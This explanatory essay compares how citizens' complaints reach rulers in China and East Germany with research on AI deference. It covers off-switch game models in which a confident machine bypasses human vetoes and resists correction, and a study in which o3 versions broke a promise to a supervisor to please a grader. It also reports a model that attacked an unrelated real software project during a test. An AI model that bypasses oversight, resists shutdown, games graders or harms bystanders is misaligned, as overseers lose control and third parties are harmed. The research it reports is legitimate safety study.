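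Suppose two villages of the same size each need 60 tonnes of grain. The state expects the first to grow 100 tonnes and takes 40, and expects the second to grow 65 and takes 5. If both harvests come in 30 percent short, the first village grows 70 tonnes and keeps 30, while the second grows 45.5 and keeps 40.5, so the village with the better farmland has the worse famine. An official who reported the true harvest in time would have saved lives if his superiors had believed him and cut the quota, but after Lushan such a report could end a career. Nobody can say how many people would have lived if Mao had accepted Peng's criticism, because the quota system would have been slow to adjust under any leader.

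### China's petition offices and Beijing's hotline

Chinese governments have since tried several ways to get honest reports past local officials. Within months of the army crushing the protests of 1989, four of the country's top leaders spoke about the need to answer complaints promptly. In the 1990s the party opened complaint offices in townships and some villages, and began to mark local officials down if complaints from their area reached higher levels.

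An official could avoid a bad mark by solving the problem or by stopping the complainer on the way to the capital. Many local governments did the latter, sending "retrievers" to Beijing to catch petitioners and hold them in illegal "black jails" before taking them home. In 2010 the central government began to close more than 5,000 local liaison offices that had served this purpose, and in 2013 a Beijing court sentenced ten retrievers from Henan. Estimates of how often petitions succeed range from 0.2 percent, by the sociologist Yu Jianrong, to 25 percent, by Dimitrov for Jilin province in 2007.

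Since 2019, Beijing's city government has used its telephone hotline, 12345, to rank districts and more than 300 subdistricts and townships. A resident might ring about a broken lift, uncollected rubbish or a cold radiator. The operator passes the case to the responsible office with a deadline, and someone later calls the resident to ask whether the office got in touch, whether it solved the problem and whether the resident is satisfied. The answers go into a monthly ranking, and district leaders have to account for poor results in front of the city's party chief.

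By the city's own figures, the hotline received more than 130 million requests in its first five years, and the share resolved rose from 53 percent to about 95 percent. This resolution rate isn't comparable with the success rates for petitions, because many callers want only information or a simple repair, whereas people who take a petition to the capital have usually failed everywhere else. Officials who depend on callers' ratings also have a reason to plead for good ones. But residents can see whether the lift works, so their ratings are harder to fake than an office's report on its own work.

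As in Bulgaria, the caller provides the information, and the higher authority has leverage over officials because it decides who gets promoted. This can work very well when the city wants the problem fixed, as with a broken lift, but not when the complaint is about a demolition that the city itself ordered.

### Criticism and organizing

A hotline call is also private. Dimitrov told CACR that a government can settle a complaint without anyone else hearing of it, whereas a protest is public, and others may join. O'Donnell's idea of horizontal voice, or talk among citizens, came from life in Argentina under the military government that seized power in 1976. The generals frightened people out of talking to one another, so people could not discover that others had the same grievance. O'Donnell argued that vertical voice, or what people say to the authorities, is weak without such talk because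 each person then faces the government alone.

Chinese censors seem to have made a similar distinction. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of officials and policies than praise, but they were much more likely to remove posts about events that might bring people together in the street, whether the posts attacked the government or supported it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, a rumour spread that iodized salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but censors removed many of the posts about it because it was sending crowds to the shops.

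In 2014 the three researchers followed this with an experiment in which they opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites, published their own posts and recorded which ones the censors blocked. They got the same result. Their data are from the early 2010s, and Chinese censorship has tightened since. Dimitrov told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that most letters of complaint are about social and economic matters, and that people who complain about strictly political matters, even in private, can expect repercussions.

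Liu Shaoqi's 1962 speech made nearly the same distinction, excusing people who had criticized the communes on their own but condemning the man who supposedly had a faction. In both cases the leaders wanted to know what was going wrong but didn't want anyone to gain the power to punish them. This made the information they received less reliable, because people who can compare experiences give a ruler more reliable reports, as Battaglini and colleagues found in their experiments.

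A ruler with nothing to fear from crowds would have less reason to censor in this way, and might let citizens organize, march and publish as they pleased. Such a country could look freer than China from the outside, although its ruler might ignore everything its citizens said and did.

### East Germany in 1989

East Germany's government suppressed horizontal voice for forty years, and for most of that time exit helped it. People who detested the government tried to reach West Germany, where they could become citizens at once. Even after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the authorities could expel a troublesome writer to the West, and they sold the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners to the West German government. Polish dissidents, who had no second Polish state to move to, built a much stronger opposition. The difference fits Hirschman's original idea that exit removes the people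 who would otherwise speak up.

The pattern broke in 1989. In September, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands went. Others climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague. In early October sealed trains carried them west through East Germany, and thousands of people, many hoping to jump aboard, fought with police at Dresden station. In Leipzig, people who wanted to emigrate had begun to chant "We want out" after the Monday prayers at a city church. Others soon answered with "We're staying here", and the crowds grew. About 70,000 people marched on 9 October, and the police and soldiers who had gathered to stop them let them pass. Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, resigned nine days later. The Wall opened on 9 November.

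Hirschman revised his view in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). He argued that exit and voice had strengthened each other because leaving had become a public act. Families who met on the road to Hungary or crowded into an embassy found that they were part of a movement, and people back home saw it on West German television, whereas a family that slipped over the border at night would have taken its grievance with it. The government's failure to stop them showed that its authority was collapsing, so protest looked less dangerous. The exodus also upset people who had no wish to leave, including loyal party members, and some of them spoke up for the first time. This is close to what Hirschman had originally meant by loyalty.

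Much of the flight and protest in East Germany did not require leverage over the ruler. The people who left wanted a different life, and few of them were trying to bargain with Honecker. Their neighbours learned from these departures, and again from each march, how many others were unhappy. Even people with no power over their ruler could have shared this knowledge and come out in larger numbers every Monday.

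The marches and departures made it harder for Honecker's government to carry on, though he probably learned little from the news of them. He had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in the world, and Matovski lists him with Zhivkov among the leaders who fell despite good information. The country was losing the doctors, nurses and skilled workers it had built a wall to keep. The government could stop the marches only by force, but the Soviet Union was no longer willing to supply that force, and the government's own men might have refused to fire. In Bulgaria that December, Zhivkov's successor remarked during a demonstration that it would be better if the tanks came. Dimitrov thinks that the crews might not have obeyed, and that tanks might have brought even more people into the streets.

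Exit and voice could therefore strengthen each other even when citizens had no leverage, but the government gave way because it still needed workers and armed men who would follow orders. China's government faced enormous crowds in Beijing in the spring of 1989, although complaints to its offices had been falling for several years. Most Chinese people lived in the countryside and had little part in the protests. The reformers in the leadership had not won over the army, and the soldiers obeyed their orders on the night of 3 June.

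## AI as the decision-maker: a model of deference and tests of current systems

The East German and Chinese governments of 1989 both depended on armed men who could refuse orders. A government that replaced its police and officials with AI systems would depend on those systems instead, and if AI also did the governing, citizens would have only the AI to complain to. How much an objection mattered would then depend on the AI's aims and its confidence in its own judgement. Researchers have modelled an AI that has good reason to listen, and have tested how existing systems treat people who have no power over them.

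### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being turned off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would keep its off switch working anyway. In the game, a robot has a plan that will affect a person. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch; turn itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants only what is good for her, but it isn't sure whether the plan is. She knows whether it is, but she can't write down everything she wants in a form the robot could follow.

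The robot is a well-meaning ruler with no aims of its own. The person has no leverage over it because it can disable the switch at any time, so she keeps her veto only as long as the robot chooses to leave it with her.

If the person with the off switch never makes mistakes, the robot can't do better than wait for her decision, even if it is almost certain that its plan is good. She will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it would do harm. But her choice has to depend on how good the plan is. If the robot thought she pressed the switch at random, it would have no reason to wait for her.

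People make mistakes, so suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person misjudges it with probability e, whether it is good or bad. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1). If the robot waits, it gains 10 with probability p(1 − e), when the plan is good and she allows it, and loses 10 with probability (1 − p)e, when the plan is bad and she allows it. Waiting is therefore worth 10(p − e). The table gives the results when she is wrong 5 percent of the time.

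| Robot's confidence in the plan (p) | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot's confidence after she objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 84% |

When p is above one half, the robot gains by waiting only while p is below 1 − e, which is 0.95 here. At 0.6, an objection would leave it nearly sure the plan was bad, so it gives her the chance to object. At 0.99, it would still be 84 percent sure of the plan after she objected, so it goes ahead without asking. It gives her interests the same weight in both cases, but in the second it calculates that if they disagree, she is more likely to be the one who is wrong.

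A ruler that listened to her without giving her a switch would make the same calculation, and would drop the plan if her objection left it less than half sure. A complaint and a veto have the same effect while p is below 0.95. Above that, only a veto would stop the plan, but the ruler no longer wants her to have one.

A second, independent objection from someone equally reliable would lower even the 0.99 ruler's confidence in the plan to about 0.22. Larger stakes also make waiting more worthwhile. If a bad plan would cost 100 instead of 10, acting at once would be worth 8.9 and waiting for one person's verdict about 9.4, so the robot would wait even at 0.99.

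Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is less certain, and less reason when her choices are more random. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A ruler could likewise sincerely think of its citizens as toddlers and never let them stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

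Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. A machine that is less sure than the evidence warrants passes up good plans. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a machine lost more value when it had more options, and a machine that governed would have a great many.

### When the machine has learned enough

The robot in the game can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. A real machine could also watch people, read what they write and ask them questions. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that such a machine would defer only until it had learned all it could about what people want.

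Suppose a machine governs a district where people want a road, a clinic or a well, and it assigns each the same probability. The right one is worth 10 and the others nothing, so a guess is worth about 3.3. The residents know which they want but would build it worse, so letting them take over is worth 6. If those were the only options, the machine would step aside. But it could also stay in charge, watch the residents for a month and then build the right thing itself, which is worth 9 allowing for the delay. It therefore refuses to step aside now, and once it has learned what they want, it has even less reason to do so.

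These residents do well because they get what they wanted. But a machine that judges what people want by what they spend money on will wrongly conclude that gamblers want more betting shops, and watching them for longer will only make it more certain. If they ask it to close the shops, its conclusion won't change, because the machine will already have accounted for such requests. Arbital adds that a machine that could foresee becoming certain would have reason to resist correction from the start.

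Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces the objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised it in response to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game comes from. Its example is an AI that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI would have every reason to ask people about the colour, and their answers would affect what it did. But it would have no doubts about making paperclips, so objections to the paperclips themselves would not change its behaviour.

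One reply is that a machine that had correctly learned what people want would no longer need correcting. Arbital accepts this, but points out that somebody must first give the machine assumptions that lead it to the right answer. It adds that as of 2017 nobody had a formal proposal that survived scrutiny. Citizens' objections would then matter most while the machine was still learning, and what it learned from them would depend on assumptions its designers had made before anyone complained.

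Designers could instead build deference into the machine's objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of objectives meant to guarantee that a machine leaves its off switch working. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the design ranks these objectives in strict order and doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for a machine with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, which would have no reason to resist being shut down. It also summarizes work by Milli and colleagues, who conclude that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine that has an accurate model of what they really want can serve them better than one that follows their orders.

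A machine built to obey would stop when told to, even if it was sure the objector was mistaken. That would protect people from an overconfident machine, but only the people whose orders it was built to follow. If only a small elite could stop the machine, everyone else would again have to persuade the elite.

### Machines that know things people don't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows and also knows her own wishes. But a machine with access to a government's records and sensors would know much that citizens didn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side some private information, while keeping their interests identical and the person perfectly rational.

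In the main example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

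If the assistant always asks permission, she can't tell which code it has. Her average payoff from saying yes would be −1 with the old system and 2 with the new one, so she says yes only if she has the new system, and their overall average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. She then knows the code is new when it asks, and the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses her half the time, even though their goals are identical.

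Better-informed people don't necessarily get more say. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks before running code when the woman knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the whole number, it asks about one kind of code and runs the other without permission, because her fuller knowledge makes it better to ask only when her answer matters most. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she decides less often.

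Garber and colleagues also let the human and the assistant exchange cheap talk before acting. The assistant can always leave the decision to her if it can tell her everything it has seen, but it never needs to if she can tell it everything she has seen. In this model, voice that carries only information can therefore fully replace the power to stop the machine. Likewise, citizens who could tell a perfectly well-meaning ruler everything they knew would lose nothing by having no veto.

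That is the most encouraging result for information-only voice in this literature, but it holds only if the ruler's objective includes everything people care about. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs in such models may leave out part of what a person wants. If they do, a machine that maximizes those payoffs without asking her may do things she would have stopped. People must also be able to put what they know into words, which the original off-switch game assumed they couldn't fully do.

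The researchers also considered a less sophisticated person, who infers nothing from being asked by the assistant. Giving this person more information can make the outcome worse, so a machine acting only in her interest could have a reason to keep her less informed.

### Language models in charge of the money

Current AI systems aren't perfectly well-meaning, and researchers can test what they do when someone depends on them completely. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight language models play the dictator game. They phrased the task in ten neutral ways and gave each version to each model up to ten times.

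Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people playing dictator give away about 28 percent on average. When a model departed from an equal split, it usually gave away more than half. Versions of Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while the Qwen model kept the larger share more often than the others did. The splits could also depend on trivial details. For example, Gemini gave away a far larger share of an amount in "BTC" than of the same amount in "Bitcoin".

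These results are weak evidence of how a model would divide something it needed. A language model has no use for ten dollars, so it gives up nothing by sharing the money, and its answer may reflect only what people usually write about fairness. A machine ruler would be dividing land, electricity and computing power that it could use for its own projects. The eight models are also old now, and some were small even for their time.

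The models' generosity also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before anyone else speaks to it. When Einwiller and colleagues used the long prompt written for DeepSeek's chatbot, several of the other models became noticeably more generous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, made a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, less generous with one word. It gave away 46.4 percent of the money under neutral instructions, 49.1 percent when the prompt described it as generous, and 22.1 percent when the prompt described it as selfish.

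Zhang and colleagues then looked inside the model for patterns of activity that distinguished generous from selfish decisions. By strengthening or weakening those patterns, without changing the prompt, they could move its choices towards an equal split or towards giving nothing. The same adjustment worked in other games. In a trust game, the model normally handed 16.4 percent of its money to a partner who might return some of it. Adjusting the patterns in one direction raised this to 43.2 percent, and adjusting them in the other cut it to 2.8 percent. The adjustment had almost no effect on the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it wasn't simply pushing every number up or down.

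In practice, the kindness of a model like this one depends on whoever writes its instructions or can alter its workings, so citizens who relied on it would be relying on that person. A human ruler's sympathy may be weak, but nobody can remove it by editing written instructions.

Recipients in these games never spoke, so the experiments don't show whether asking moves a language model as it moves human dictators. Research on reasoning gives some reason to doubt that it does. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that language models that reason before answering make more consistent choices and tend to maximize expected gains, more like the optimizing ruler of the formal models. But when the researchers told one such model to feel afraid, it refused nearly every gamble, however good the odds. Emotional language can therefore change what these systems do,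 but here it was an instruction to the model itself, and a hungry citizen's plea might not have the same effect.

### Giving way to objections

Users often tell chatbots that an answer is wrong. A model treats these objections as evidence only if it gives way more often when the user is right. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and a user disputes every answer. If the model gives way half the time regardless of who is right, it will abandon 40 correct answers and correct at most 10 mistakes.

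In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mathematical and medical questions, then argued against their answers. They pressed for the right answer when the model had been wrong and for a wrong one when it had been right, and counted the two kinds of change separately. The models gave way in about 58 percent of cases. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 44 percent of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15 percent.

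Changing their answers when users objected therefore made the models more accurate overall, though these totals partly reflect how often the models were wrong to begin with. Plain objections led to the most corrections, and objections backed by a citation led to the most new errors. Users who knew how to sound authoritative could therefore win more wrong concessions than users who simply said they disagreed. All three models have since been replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

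A ruler that gave way like this would concede to people with no leverage, but it would also concede to the next petitioner, who might want the opposite. To protect citizens, it would need to tell good objections from bad ones, and being agreeable wouldn't give it that ability.

### Pleasing the grader

A model may be agreeable because training rewarded agreement. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores a model's outputs, and training changes the model to produce more of what scored well. Users can tell the model what they want, but the grader's scores reshape it. If the model comes to aim for high scores, it will do what users want only when that scores well.

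Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by making the grader and the users disagree. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model with the goal of pleasing users would follow the users' style in both cases.

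The versions often followed the grader instead, and later versions tended to do so more than earlier ones. The result was similar when OpenAI's leadership took the place of the users in the test. When the documents set users against the leadership and left the grader out, the models' preferences changed much less during training. The models were therefore becoming more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

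In a more troubling test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
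|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version could be very honest, but this depended heavily on which behaviour it thought would score well. It had not been through the safety training that companies normally add before release, so released models may behave better. The rising trend was also stronger in some tasks than in others. But Højmark and colleagues point to signs of the same behaviour in newer systems, including early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

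Such a model resembles the Chinese county clerk who answers letters because superiors grade the office on it. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers warn that the model might behave differently where grading is absent or "no longer has leverage". A model that treated people well to earn a good score would lose that reason once nobody could retrain it. Until then, it could look exactly like one that cared about them, because both would behave in ways that scored well.

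### Knowing who would be hurt

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a more direct case by accident. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but it treated the incident as serious and investigated why the model had attacked. When the institute replayed the situation, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

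If the model had attacked only because it didn't realize anyone would be hurt, the extra information should have made it attack less. A complaint from the maintainer with only this information might have had just as little effect. But the model may not have believed what it was told, since developers often test models with invented people. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same situation, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to cases they believed were real.

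### Refusal by AI systems

Citizens who can't persuade a ruler have sometimes been saved by the people the ruler relied on. In its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic proposes that AI systems take over this role. It notes that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that replacing those others with AI could remove an important check. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power this way, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request.

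Such systems would constrain a human ruler who depended on them, because the systems could withhold their help. The ruler might give up a planned coup without anyone having to refuse. This would protect citizens, but they wouldn't control it. They couldn't decide when the systems should refuse, or offer to end the refusal in return for a concession, as strikers can.

Citizens without leverage could still inform an AI decision-maker. Suppose a president orders AI systems to arrest the members of an electoral commission, claiming that they took bribes. If the commissioners show the systems that the charge is false, and the systems refuse to make the arrests, a complaint backed by no threat will have stopped a president who would have ignored it. Bulgarians' complaints to higher authorities worked similarly. The president would have good reason to block such messages or give the systems false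 evidence, and a system with access only to the government's files might mistake a coup for a lawful arrest.

Machines would also refuse in a different pattern from people. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that they all comply is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one model do the work instead, and that model has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that they all comply is 99 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the chance that they all comply is higher than 1 in 23,000, but a ruler can rarely be sure of every one of them. Identical copies could also all refuse at once, which few armies have ever done, so the outcome would depend on how reliably a single model refused.

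A would-be dictator whose AI refused to help could look for another model or retrain the one that refused. The constitution offers limited protection against retraining. Under it, Claude may decline to take part in something but shouldn't resist correction or shutdown by those legitimately responsible for it. There is good reason for this restriction, since a machine that resisted every correction it thought illegitimate would be very dangerous if it judged badly. But a ruler who had captured the company or its computers could switch off the systems that refused and train replacements that didn't. Soldiers can be replaced too, but finding and training a new army takes time, and the new soldiers will also have families.

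The proposal would therefore restore a threat against human rulers only as long as they needed machines that they couldn't quickly alter or replace. The threat's credibility would depend on the machines' values, and tests of current systems give reasons for caution about these values. One word in a prompt halved a small model's generosity, and Mythos 5, made by the company that wrote the constitution, attacked a stranger's project although it could explain why that was wrong. If the ruler were a machine and its police and soldiers were copies of it, they would have no separate judgement with which to refuse its orders.
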